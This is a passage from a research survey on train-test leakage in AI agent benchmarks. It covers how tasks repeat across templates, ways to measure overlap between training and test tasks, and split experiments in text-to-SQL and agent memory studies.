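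Many of the counts in the table come from papers that trained agents on these benchmarks. *Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes splits of WebArena and WorkArena, and *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The numbers for the τ-bench family come from *Trajectory2Gym* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *CRMWeaver* (2025) gives the composition of CRMArena-Pro, a successor to CRMArena, which Patel and colleagues used.

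| Benchmark | What repeats | Tasks | Training and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 69 templates | 690, ten per template | No official split |
| WebArena | 241 templates | 812, about 3.4 per template | No official split; *Mem-π* uses 647 / 165 |
| WorkArena | 33 templates | Generated from random seeds | *Mem-π* uses 20 / 10 seeds per template |
| AndroidWorld | 116 templates | Generated with random values | No official split |
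| CRMArena-Pro | 19 task types | 3,800, or 200 per type | No official split |
| ALFWorld | 6 task types | Generated household games | Official: 3,553 / 134 "unseen" |
| ScienceWorld | 30 task types at 3 levels | Generated variations | Ma and colleagues use 1,620 / 540 |
| τ-bench retail | Recurring requests | 115 test tasks | Separate training tasks |
| τ-bench airline | Recurring requests | 50 | No separate training tasks |
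| τ²-bench retail | Recurring requests | 114 | Official: 74 / 40 |
| τ²-bench airline | Recurring requests | 50 | Official: 30 / 20 |
| τ²-bench telecom | Task components | 40 test tasks | Official split |
| τ-Knowledge | Policy documents | 97 | *SENTINEL* uses 57 / 40 |

The entries in the second column vary in how narrowly they define a task. A WorkBench template fixes almost the whole request, whereas a CRMArena-Pro type such as "Sales Cycle Understanding" covers 100 questions about business customers and 100 about consumers. If all questions of a type require the same steps, a random split would give complete overlap, but questions of the same type might require different steps.

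Counting templates does not work well for the telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench*, because a program generates them by combining small components (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). As an invented example, suppose there were ten components and every task combined three of them, giving 120 possible tasks. Each task would share exactly two components with 21 others, so a random split would almost always put at least one of those 21 in the training set. A test task can therefore be a new combination of components seen in training, which a yes-or-no measure of overlap cannot describe.

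### How recent papers split the tasks

Several recent splits deliberately draw all their test tasks from templates used in training. For WorkArena, Wang and colleagues used different random seeds to generate 20 training tasks and 10 test tasks from each of the 33 templates, so every test task shares its template with 20 training tasks. Their experiments measure how well past experience helps with further instances of known templates, but not with new templates.

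For ScienceWorld, Ma and colleagues took 18 training and 6 test episodes from each of the 90 combinations of task type and difficulty level. Episodes within a combination differ only in their variation number, which determines the objects and the layout of the simulated world. They compared full identifiers (task type, level and variation) and found no duplicates among the 540 test episodes. This confirms that the split keeps individual tasks apart, but the check cannot detect shared task types, as the researchers state.

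In ALFWorld, the overlap between training and test tasks depends on how a template is defined. Ma and colleagues write that the training and test sets share no instruction templates, because the games use different combinations of object, receptacle and layout. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, write that the "seen" and "unseen" test sets differ in whether the object and receptacle configuration appeared in training. But all six task types occur in both the training and test sets. For example, 610 training games and 31 unseen test games involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The overlap is 100% if "put a clean {object} on the {receptacle}" counts as a template, but it can be zero if the template includes the specific object and receptacle. The first definition is more useful for studying leakage, because an agent can reuse the plan for a clean mug when the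 task is about a clean plate. Any overlap figure should state what the template leaves blank.

The chance that a test task shares a template with a training task also depends on the size of the training set, as two splits of WebArena show. *Mem-π* follows earlier work in using 647 tasks for training and 165 for testing, which is the number of tasks in WebArena-Lite. If those 165 tasks were a random sample, a test task from a template with three instances would have a 96% chance of sharing that template with at least one training task. Huang and colleagues instead train on 20 tasks from each sub-domain, such as shopping or Reddit, and test on the rest. In a sub-domain of 180 tasks, the same test task would have only a 21% chance, again assuming random selection. Two papers that report success on "held-out WebArena tasks" can therefore differ widely in how many of their test tasks share a template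 with training tasks.

The airline tasks of τ-bench are the clearest case of reuse. Since they have no separate training set, Hu and colleagues built their training interactions from the same 50 tasks that they used for testing, with new conversations in the test. They label this a "seen-task, transductive setting" and do not present the result as generalization to new tasks. For τ-bench retail they used separate training tasks, and for τ²-bench they followed the official split. They note that the training and test examples for BFCL, their function-calling test, are separate, but similar tool behaviour may still occur in both.

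*SENTINEL* comes closest to a template-level split. Its banking benchmark, τ-Knowledge, requires an agent to search 698 policy documents before it acts on a customer's account. The 97 tasks had no official split, so Wang and colleagues made one that keeps tasks with the same required documents in the same set. They also balanced topic and difficulty between the sets, using 24 earlier evaluation runs to measure difficulty. AppWorld's designers also keep variants of one scenario in the same set.

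Grouping tasks by the documents they require makes sense when the main challenge is to find and apply the right policy, because an agent that has seen one task already knows the relevant rules for others that use the same documents. It doesn't remove every near-copy, since tasks that require different documents could still have the same sequence of steps, and tasks that share only some of their documents could end up on opposite sides of the train-test split.

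### Measuring similarity without template labels

If a benchmark records which template produced each task, an evaluator can look up the overlap between test and training tasks. For benchmarks without these labels, such as τ-bench, the evaluator has to decide how similar two tasks must be to count as near-copies. The evaluator can compare the wording of the instructions, their meaning or the agent's calls, but none of these is reliable alone.

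The simplest method blanks out names, dates and numbers and checks whether the remaining text is identical. It takes little compute and rarely matches tasks from different templates, but it misses differently worded tasks from the same template. WorkBench has three wordings per template, so the method would find 207 patterns instead of 69. Even so, if each template's ten instances are split roughly evenly among the wordings, about 94% of the tasks in a random 30% test set would exactly match a training task after blanking.

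Embedding distance can match instructions that are worded differently. An embedding model converts each instruction into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Evaluators usually compare two vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. This could match "Give Sofia all of Lena's customers" with "Sofia is taking over all of Lena's customers". However, a request to give Lena all of Sofia's customers would probably also score high, as would two emails on the same subject when one needs a reply and the other needs deleting. The evaluator must also choose a cut-off, and one reasonable way is to calibrate it on a benchmark with known templates, such as WorkBench, before applying it to one without them.

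A comparison of calls is closer to what an agent would copy from a trajectory. One such measure ignores the arguments and finds the longest series of function names that appears in the same order in both trajectories. If that series has length L and the trajectories have lengths a and b, the similarity is 2L / (a + b). The next table compares four test tasks with a training task in which the agent cancels Carlos's three future meetings with one search and three deletions. The numbers of meetings are invented.

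| Test task | Same template? | Text after blanking | Call similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel all future meetings with Yuki, who has eight | Yes | Identical | 0.57 |
| Yuki is leaving; cancel all future meetings, of which there are three | Yes | Different | 1.00 |
| Cancel my meetings on Friday before 10:30, of which there are three | No | Different | 1.00 |
| Cancel my next meeting with Yuki | No | Nearly identical | 0.67 |

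In the first row, the five-event limit forces a second search, so the trajectory has ten calls instead of four. The similarity drops to 0.57 although the template is the same. In the third row, the template is new because the agent picks the meetings by time instead of by name, but the similarity is still 1.00 because the measure ignores arguments.

Hu and colleagues developed a more detailed representation of trajectories to choose varied training data for agents. For each decision the model should learn from, they record whether a call reads or changes data, what kind of object it concerns, the roles and types of its arguments, the form of the response, and whether an error came just before. For instance, they record `cancel_pending_order` as an irreversible change to a commerce object, and the order number as an identifier in text form. The sequence of these descriptions is the trajectory's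 path. Paths omit exact function names and values, so the same path can occur in different apps. Hu and colleagues did not use paths to measure leakage, but an evaluator could count how many test trajectories have a path that also occurs in training.

Exact path matching would still miss the eight-meeting Yuki task. Any method based on calls also requires a trajectory for every test task, taken either from an agent's runs, which may contain detours or mistakes, or from an answer key, which may be incomplete. WorkBench's key lists only changes to the databases, so all 122 tasks that need no action would have the same empty sequence. Short trajectories are also likely to match by chance. In the main pool of 34,772 training interactions that Hu and colleagues assembled, 40.9% contained at most two decisions for the model to learn from.

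Because the methods fail in different ways, an evaluator could use blanked-out text to find the certain matches, then use embeddings and calls to find candidates for a person or language model to check. Reporting the overlap at several cut-offs would show whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off chosen.

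## Controlled experiments that change only the split

The most direct way to measure the effect of repeated formats is to keep the dataset and method fixed and change only which examples go into the training and test sets. Most experiments of this kind use text-to-SQL, the task of translating an English question into a query in the database language SQL. Like a short plan of API calls, an SQL query has a structure with slots for names, dates and numbers. The earliest experiments below, from 2018 and 2019, used small neural networks that learned the task entirely from the training set. The experimental designs are still useful, although the accuracies are out of date.

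### Splitting by question and by query

In 2018, text-to-SQL researchers normally used a question split, which only ensures that no pair of question and query appears in both the training and test sets. "What states border Texas?" could be in the training set and "What states border Massachusetts?" in the test set, although their queries differ only in a name. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) compared this instance-level split with a template-level one, the query split, in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*. They replaced the names and values in each query with variables, merged queries that became identical, and randomly assigned each distinct query, with all its questions, to one set.

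They also built a baseline that can do nothing but fill slots:

1. Collect all query templates from the training set.
2. For a new question, let a small neural network choose one of these templates.
3. Let the same network mark which words of the question belong in which slots.

This baseline cannot produce a query whose template is missing from the training set, so it scores zero on the query split. On the question split of Advising, a dataset of university students' questions about courses, it scored 80%, higher than any of the five other systems compared. On the question split of ATIS, a flight-booking dataset, it scored 46%, and the best system scored 51%.

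That best system was a network that writes the query piece by piece and can copy words from the question. The table compares its accuracy with the baseline's on eight datasets. The third column is the score of a perfect slot-filler, which always picks the right training template if there is one, so it measures template overlap under the question split. Accuracies are percentages, with the question split first and the query split second.

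| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template overlap (%) | Slot-filling baseline | Copying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 100 | 80 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 95 → 0 | 100 → 4 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 69 | 46 → 0 | 51 → 32 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 84 | 52 → 0 | 59 → 5 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 78 | 57 → 0 | 71 → 20 |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 47 | 0 → 0 | 26 → 9 |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 25 | 1 → 0 | 12 → 4 |
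| Academic | 1.1 | 11 | 0 → 0 | 81 → 74 |

Unlike the baseline, the copying model could generate new queries, but on Advising it rarely did. Of 705 outputs analyzed on the query split, 675 matched another query in the dataset except for the names, so the model had mostly learned to choose among known queries. On ATIS, it more often produced queries that matched no existing template. Some of these recombined pieces of training queries, which a system must do to succeed on new queries.

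Changing the split also changes the test questions. Because Finegan-Dollak and colleagues assigned queries at random, neither test set should be harder on average. One could still be harder by chance, especially in Restaurants, which has only 23 distinct queries, but chance cannot plausibly explain drops of 70 and 96 points.

### Why some datasets changed less

IMDB, Yelp and Academic have between 1.1 and 1.5 questions per distinct query, so the two splits are nearly the same. Academic is the clearest example, with an overlap of 11% and a drop of 7 points. The drops on IMDB and Yelp were also small in points, but the copying model lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on each. Its scores there were already low, and a quarter to a half of the test questions still had a template in training.

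Finegan-Dollak and colleagues then tested whether removing the repetition would help models with new queries. They made a version of the query split with only one question per query for Advising, ATIS, GeoQuery and Restaurants. Accuracy stayed the same or fell. This makes sense because extra wordings of a known query teach a model different ways to ask for the same thing, and deleting them adds no new query structures. Reducing repetition makes the question-split score less misleading, but it doesn't make new queries easier. The 74% on Academic's new queries probably has a different cause. All its questions begin with "return me", followed by the desired field and perhaps some conditions, so a new query is mostly a rearrangement of familiar parts.

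The notation used to define a template also matters. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated the comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with logical forms, another way to write down a question's meaning, the choice of split had little effect. One possible reason is that logical forms follow the wording more closely than SQL does. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms, so a split by logical form can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The researchers suggest instead that logical forms encourage a model to learn reusable parts, and both explanations could be true.

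### CFQ: familiar parts in new combinations

A query split ensures that test templates are new, but not that they are very different from the training templates. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, developed a way to control this difference. They generated CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a query for the Freebase database, and recorded which rules produced each question. They call individual rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. Their splits keep the atoms similar between training and test while making the compounds as different as possible.

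For example, the training set might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every name, verb and question form in the test set also appears in training, but the pairings of verb and question form are new. The hardest calendar split in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing* (2023) applies the same idea to office requests. Its training requests involve either creating an event or consulting an organization chart, and its test requests involve both.

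To measure how different two sets are, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient. If p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set, then

C_α = Σ over k of p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

which is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the sets have no items in common. Atom divergence is 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms. Compound divergence is 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds, with weights that avoid counting overlapping compounds twice.

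The small exponent makes compound divergence depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training. Suppose a compound makes up 10% of the test set. It adds 0.10 to the sum if its training share is also 10%, and nothing if it never occurs in training. At a training share of 1%, it still adds 0.079 with α = 0.1, but only 0.032 with α = 0.5. So a few training examples are enough for a compound to count as mostly familiar.

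A program builds the splits by adding examples one at a time to either set, choosing each so that both divergences stay close to their targets. In a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, atom divergence is at most 0.02 and compound divergence is as high as the program can make it, about 0.7 for CFQ. Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on CFQ and on SCAN, a simpler dataset of commands such as "turn left twice and jump". The accuracies are percentages:

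| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The CFQ training sets had about 96,000 examples, and the networks stayed above 95% accuracy on random splits with a tenth as many, so a shortage of data does not explain the drop. Across splits of varying difficulty, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length. The most common error was leaving out part of the question, such as the condition that someone "executive produced" a film.

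CFQ also shows that a template-level split may not be enough. When Keysers and colleagues split CFQ by query pattern, so that no test pattern occurred in training, compound divergence was only 0.008. CFQ has about 35,000 query patterns, so dividing them randomly leaves nearly all the common combinations on both sides. Even on the random split, about 27% of the test patterns were new, and the networks must have solved most of them to reach 97% or more. The networks could handle new templates as long as the combinations inside them were familiar. An agent benchmark can therefore share no templates between training and test and still test little beyond small variations on the training tasks.

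*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to datasets that were not generated from rules. It requires every atom to occur at least once in the training set, then swaps examples between the training and test sets to raise compound divergence. The resulting splits can be much harder than template splits.

### What later models achieved

Accuracy on the MCD splits rose quickly. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, compare several systems by their average accuracy on CFQ's three MCD splits:

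| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 34.6 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 49.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned to write a simplified query notation | 83.9 |
| LeAR, a specialized parser | 90.9 |
| Codex, prompted with examples and a decomposition of the question | 95.0 |

In the best method, OpenAI's code-writing model Codex first breaks the question into simpler ones. A program then picks training examples that cover the parts, and Codex translates the simple questions before the full one. The examples came from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. On 500 questions from the first MCD split, Codex reached 80.8% with ordinary examples and no decomposition, compared with 65.0% for the fine-tuned T5-3B on that split's whole test set. Drozdov and colleagues gave Codex readable names instead of Freebase's codes, which made the task somewhat easier.

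These results show that prompted models can combine familiar parts in new ways, but they don't show how much a near-copy in the prompt would have added. Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, measured this more directly. They used a template-level split of GeoQuery and one MCD split each of CFQ and SCAN, and gave models examples from either the same side of the split as the test item or the other side. In both cases they chose examples that covered as many of the test item's words and query symbols as possible, so that a model would not fail merely because it lacked the vocabulary. Their relative gap is the share of its same-side accuracy that a model loses when the examples come from the other side, so a fall from 40% to 30% is a relative gap of 25%.

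In all four model families, larger models had a smaller relative gap on GeoQuery. Only the two Codex models scored above 1% on CFQ and SCAN, so those results provide little information about other models. Using ten examples instead of one reduced Codex's relative gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but increased it on SCAN.

Other comparisons suggest that prompted models depend less on familiar templates than fine-tuned models do. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) reports 86% for a prompted GPT-4 system on a template-level split, against 67% to 74% for fine-tuned T5 and Llama 3 models. On a hospital dataset where training and test queries are more alike, the fine-tuned models did better, with 64% to 71% against 54% for GPT-4. That dataset also contains unanswerable questions, so the reversal may have other causes. *EHR-SeqSQL* (2024) also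 finds that ChatGPT generalized better than fine-tuned models to new combinations of known query parts when each question stood alone.

### Worked examples at a measured distance

*Know Your Context Bank* (Li, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for current prompted models. It kept a bank of 1,501 example questions and queries fixed and used language models to write test questions at chosen distances from the bank, rather than re-splitting a dataset. At the nearest distance, the question is reworded and the query is unchanged. At greater distances, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the query's logic is new. A separate scoring model checked each distance by comparing the decisions in the queries, such as which records to count and which conditions to apply.

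Gemini-3.8-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5 answered the questions both without examples and with the three bank entries that shared the most words with each question as examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with these examples.

| Test question | Gemini-3.8-Flash | Claude-Sonnet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded bank question | 76.8 → 99.0 | 75.8 → 96.7 |
| About a quarter of the logic new | 78.0 → 90.0 | 76.5 → 90.0 |
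| About half new | 76.5 → 87.0 | 78.5 → 86.0 |
| About three quarters new | 76.0 → 79.0 | 78.0 → 77.0 |
| Database not in the bank | 74.0 → 77.0 | 71.0 → 76.0 |

The gain falls from 21 or 22 points to 3 or less. Li and colleagues selected the questions so that accuracy without examples barely changes between the first four rows, which makes it hard to attribute the falling gain to harder questions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B produced a similar pattern. Compared with training on examples from other databases, training on the bank added 38 points on reworded questions, 15.5 when a quarter of the logic was new, 9 when half was new, and 1 when three quarters was new.

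Tasks that reuse a template with new values fall near the second row. In an example from the study, two questions ask how many schools in a county offer certain grades, and only the county differs. The method counts the county as one new decision out of five, which puts the pair in the range for a quarter new. Template tasks might gain somewhat more than the 12 to 13.5 points in that row, because some questions in the row also contain new kinds of conditions.

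The row where three quarters of the logic is new has only 100 questions, so Gemini's gain there comes from a net three questions. The two tested models also helped write the test questions, which may have favoured them. A second version, based on the Spider dataset, gave smaller gains that also declined, from 14.3 and 18.5 points on reworded questions to 2.0 and 6.7 points when half the logic was new.

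Li and colleagues also found that examples affected Gemini's accuracy even though they came from other databases and did not resemble the test questions. The test used 151 questions that leave a convention open, such as whether to count records or distinct customers. Gemini scored 66.2% without examples, 70.2% with examples that followed the right convention and 40.4% with examples that followed the opposite one. These conventions are much like the compulsory "#" in τ-bench order numbers.

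### Keeping all runs of an agent task together

Changing the split has also affected results for a program that predicts failure in agent runs, rather than for the agents themselves. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) recorded which steps in a run used data from which earlier steps, and tested whether this information helps predict failure beyond counts of steps and tool calls. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

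The first evaluation split runs randomly between training and test sets, so runs of the same task were often in both. A predictor that can recognize a task from the shape of a run can then use the failure rate it learned for that task. Zhao therefore repeated the evaluation with all runs of each task in the same set.

| | τ-bench | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and tasks | 660 runs of 165 tasks | 600 runs of 35 tasks |
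| AUC from counts alone, random split | 0.619 | 0.628 |
| Gain from step information, random split | +0.046 | +0.085 |
| Gain from step information, grouped by task | +0.028 | −0.011 |

On τ-bench, about 60% of the gain remained under the grouped split. On SWE-agent, a collection of software-repair runs, the gain was positive in only one of five repetitions, and its 95% interval included zero. Only five of the 35 SWE-agent tasks had any successful run, so recognizing the task would greatly help predict the outcome. With so few successful tasks, the grouped result neither establishes a gain nor rules one out.

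The τ-bench result is also uncertain. The 0.028 gain that remained after grouping by task stayed above zero across different random divisions of the same tasks, but when Zhao resampled the tasks, even the original gain had an interval that included zero (−0.005 to +0.100). Grouping by task also leaves similar tasks, such as two customers' requests to cancel an order, on opposite sides of the split, so the remaining gain may still include some leakage. This check can't be used on the study's largest gain, +0.142 on the SWE-Gym collection, because each task there has only one run.

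### What carries over to agents

Researchers could adapt the slot-filling baseline for agents. On WorkBench, it could find the nearest training trajectory and replay its calls with new names, taking event numbers from the search results. Its success rate would show what share of tasks substitution alone can solve.

The size of these drops is unlikely to carry over to current models. The 2018 networks learned SQL only from their training data, so without a familiar template they often scored close to zero. Current models have learned much more before the task begins, and in the experiment by Li and colleagues they answered about three quarters of the questions without examples. Removing near-copies should usually lower a prompted agent's score towards what it achieves without demonstrations. The score could fall further if the remaining demonstrations are misleading or make the prompt too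 long.

Agents can also read an error message and try again, whereas the text-to-SQL systems in these experiments generally had to produce a correct query without first trying it on the database. Agents should therefore depend less on a near-copy. But benchmark software often has quirks that a model could not have learned elsewhere, such as WorkBench's limit of five events per search. On tasks that depend on such quirks, a near-copy could help more than it does in text-to-SQL.

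## Experiments on agents that are given demonstrations or past experience

An agent can learn how the software works from almost any past task, but it can adapt an earlier solution only if its memory contains a near-copy of the test task. Researchers can separate these benefits by measuring how much of the gain from demonstrations or stored experience remains when the test tasks share no template with them. In most of the studies below, a large part of the gain remained. The clearest exception is a study in a household simulation, where a small model lost three quarters of its gain when its memory held only other types of task.

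### Workflow memory on WebArena

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, gave a web agent a memory of routines, or workflows, taken from its own successful runs. Their method, AWM, goes through a website's tasks one at a time:

1. The agent attempts a task with the workflows collected so far in its prompt.
2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If it did, a model extracts routines that are likely to recur, such as searching for a product, and replaces specific values with blanks, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".
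4. The new workflows go into the memory before the next task.

Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and then used those steps to look up a place's zip code.

A workflow from one WebArena task can often help with other tasks from the same template. To check whether AWM's gains depended on this, Wang and colleagues also ran it on a subset of 197 tasks, one chosen at random from each template. The table compares AWM with a GPT-4 agent that sees the same text version of each page but has no workflows. Success rates are percentages, and gains are percentage points.

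| Site | All tasks, without → with AWM | Gain | One task per template, without → with AWM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 15.0 → 35.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 → 33.2 | 12.7 |
| Shopping | 17.2 → 30.8 | 13.6 | 10.4 → 24.5 | 14.1 |
| Content management | 14.8 → 29.1 | 14.3 | 17.8 → 29.3 | 11.5 |
| Reddit | 20.2 → 50.9 | 30.7 | 23.1 → 52.2 | 29.1 |
| GitLab | 19.0 → 31.8 | 12.8 | 27.3 → 31.8 | 4.5 |
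| Maps | 25.5 → 43.3 | 17.8 | 28.6 → 39.4 | 10.8 |

About 60% of the overall gain remained on the subset, so AWM does more than reuse solutions from sibling tasks. The loss of the other 40% can't simply be attributed to shared templates, because most of the change came from the baseline, which rose by 5.5 points while AWM fell by 2.3. The baseline has no memory, so the absence of siblings can't have affected it. If the subset was easier, AWM should have risen too, and its small fall may hide a larger loss.

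That loss could also come from having less experience of any kind. Each site has only 24 to 51 tasks in the subset, and on the map site AWM's success rate rose mainly during the first 40 tasks. The agent therefore attempted much of the subset while it was still building up its memory.

The original gain is also uncertain, because the baseline's overall score of 15.0% doesn't match its scores on the individual sites. Weighted by number of tasks, those average about 18.7%, or 17.6% if the agent failed every task that spans several sites. The gain on all tasks would then be 17 or 18 points, and the gain on the subset would be 4 or 5 points smaller, instead of 8. The subset has only 197 tasks, so the 95% margin of error on its 12.7-point gain is about 9 points, and the data do not establish that the gain shrank at all.

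A cleaner test would run the same 197 tasks twice, once with a memory already filled with other tasks from the same templates and once with a memory filled with the same number of tasks from different templates.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler memory that stored whole successful runs, with duplicates and invalid steps removed, instead of short routines with blanks. It scored 35.6% on the full benchmark, practically the same as the normal version. Whole runs are most useful when a very similar task comes up again, so this result fits a benchmark with many closely related tasks. But it could also mean that GPT-4 can pick out the general routine from a whole run by itself.

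### Why the subset can't detect tailoring

SteP, an earlier web agent, uses 14 workflows that human experts wrote specifically for WebArena. It scored about the same on all tasks (33.0%) as on the subset (32.1%).

This stability doesn't mean that SteP's workflows would work equally well on new kinds of tasks. The subset removes siblings from the test sequence, which matters for a memory that learns from that sequence, but SteP's workflows were finished before the test began. Every task in the subset still comes from a WebArena template, so if an expert had written a workflow with a particular template in mind, it would help as much with one instance as with four. To detect such tailoring, an evaluator would need templates written after the workflows, preferably by someone who hadn't seen them.

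The same limitation applies to any hand-written prompt or memory that its developers refined while looking at the benchmark. Separating training and test tasks by template doesn't help if the developers have studied both.

### Workflows on unfamiliar websites

Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, has separate test sets for new tasks on familiar websites, new websites in a familiar domain, and new domains. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of AWM on it. One drew its workflows from the training set, and the other built them up during the test, as AWM did on WebArena. They compared both with MindAct, an earlier GPT-4 agent without workflows. The table shows the percentage of steps each agent got right.

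| Test set | MindAct | AWM, from training tasks | AWM, built during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar websites | 36.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| New websites, familiar domain | 30.1 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| New domains | 18.6 | 32.6 | 35.5 |

AWM's advantage was largest on new domains, at 14.0 points with training workflows and 16.9 with workflows built during the test, and smallest on new websites, at less than 4 points. Wang and colleagues report that the advantage grew as the test moved further from the training data, but the result on new websites does not fit that pattern.

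The 14-point gain on new domains is more relevant to leakage. The researchers picked training workflows for this test at random from all domains, so near-copies can hardly explain the gain. A workflow for filling in a form on a travel site may still help an agent fill in a form elsewhere. The version that learned during the test had a further advantage, since earlier test tasks on the same website could resemble later ones.

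Some of the gain may come from AWM's task format rather than its workflows. AWM and an agent called Synapse present the task in the same format, which differs from MindAct's, and a format change alone can affect accuracy. With GPT-3.5, Synapse got 30.6% of steps right when given complete examples of similar tasks, compared with 17.4% for MindAct and 34.6% for AWM. AWM also completed very few whole tasks, at most 4.8% in any of the three test sets. On new domains, the version with training workflows completed 0.7%, slightly less than MindAct's 1.0%.

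### Any example or a similar one

Experiments on AppWorld can separate the two benefits better. AppWorld has nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and payments. Each of its task templates, called scenarios, has three variants that are always kept in the same set, so no test task shares a template with a training task.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, Gupta and colleagues first had GPT-4o solve the training and development tasks, using the ones it had already solved as examples for the rest. This gave them 141 trajectories from 48 scenarios. They then tested GPT-4o on 168 new tasks with different demonstrations in its prompt. The "similar" trajectory was the one whose task description had the embedding closest to the test task's.

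| Demonstrations | Tasks completed (%) | Scenarios with all three variants completed (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed, written by hand | 50.6 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random trajectory | 58.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| The most similar trajectory | 64.0 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two random trajectories | 58.9 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two trajectories chosen as a set | 65.8 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

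Adding a random trajectory raised the score by 23.8 points. Replacing it with the most similar one added another 5.1, and using a pair chosen to cover different parts of the new task added 1.8 more. More than three quarters of the total 30.7-point gain therefore came from having any trajectory.

An arbitrary trajectory probably helps so much because every AppWorld task requires the agent to find the right functions, log in to apps, go through results page by page and report that it has finished. A trajectory for a music task shows most of these steps to an agent that has to send a payment. The prompt also told the agent that it didn't need to look up a function's documentation if an example had already shown it, which probably accounts for some of the saved steps.

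The benefit of similarity is less certain. Choosing one trajectory by a second similarity measure gave 61.0%, only 2.1 points more than choosing one at random, and differences of a few points are hard to establish with 168 tasks from 56 scenarios. Similarity had a larger effect on consistency, with the share of tasks the agent completed in repeated runs rising from 43.5% with a random trajectory to 57.1% with the most similar one.

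The pool contained no near-copies, so these numbers do not measure how much one would have added. They do show that an agent can gain 30 points from demonstrations without any template overlap. A large gain on another benchmark, such as the 33 points GPT-4o-mini gained on WorkBench in the study by Patel and colleagues, is therefore not in itself a sign of leakage.

AppWorld's harder test set has more complex tasks and includes apps that appear in none of the demonstrations. On its 417 tasks, GPT-4o completed 33.6% with the fixed hand-written trajectory and 38.7% with two trajectories chosen as a set. This gain of 5.1 points is a third of the 15.2-point gain on the normal test set. Past runs are probably less useful when they contain no examples of how the new apps' functions behave, though the harder tasks may also have reduced the gain.

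### Changing only what the memory holds

Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, came closest to isolating the effect of near-copies. They kept the model and the test tasks fixed and changed only the types of task in the memory. They considered the official test sets of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld too similar to the training tasks. On ALFWorld's official "unseen" test set, an agent based on Qwen 2.5-7B scored 29.9% without memory and 83.6% when it could look up past trajectories.

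They therefore divided the task groups of each benchmark into "easy" and "hard" ones. Ministral 3-8B, a small open model, attempted tasks of both kinds after being given trajectories from the easy groups, the hard groups or both. The trajectories came from a scripted expert and included some failures. For each test task, the agent received the two trajectories whose task descriptions were most similar to that of the test task. The table gives success rates in percent.

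| Memory contains | ALFWorld, easy tasks | ALFWorld, hard tasks | ScienceWorld, easy tasks | ScienceWorld, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| Easy tasks | 47.3 | 11.5 | 43.5 | 12.2 |
| Hard tasks | 39.7 | 47.0 | 24.1 | 15.4 |
| Both | 53.4 | 48.1 | 44.3 | 21.9 |

On ALFWorld's hard tasks, trajectories of the same types raised success from zero to 47.0%, while trajectories of other types raised it to only 11.5%, about a quarter of that gain. On the easy tasks, about 80% of the gain remained when the memory held only trajectories from hard tasks. Ferraz and colleagues note that hard ALFWorld tasks often contain the steps of easy ones, so a hard trajectory may include most of the solution to an easy task, but not the reverse. On ScienceWorld, about a third of the gain remained on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones when the memory held no trajectories of the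 matching types.

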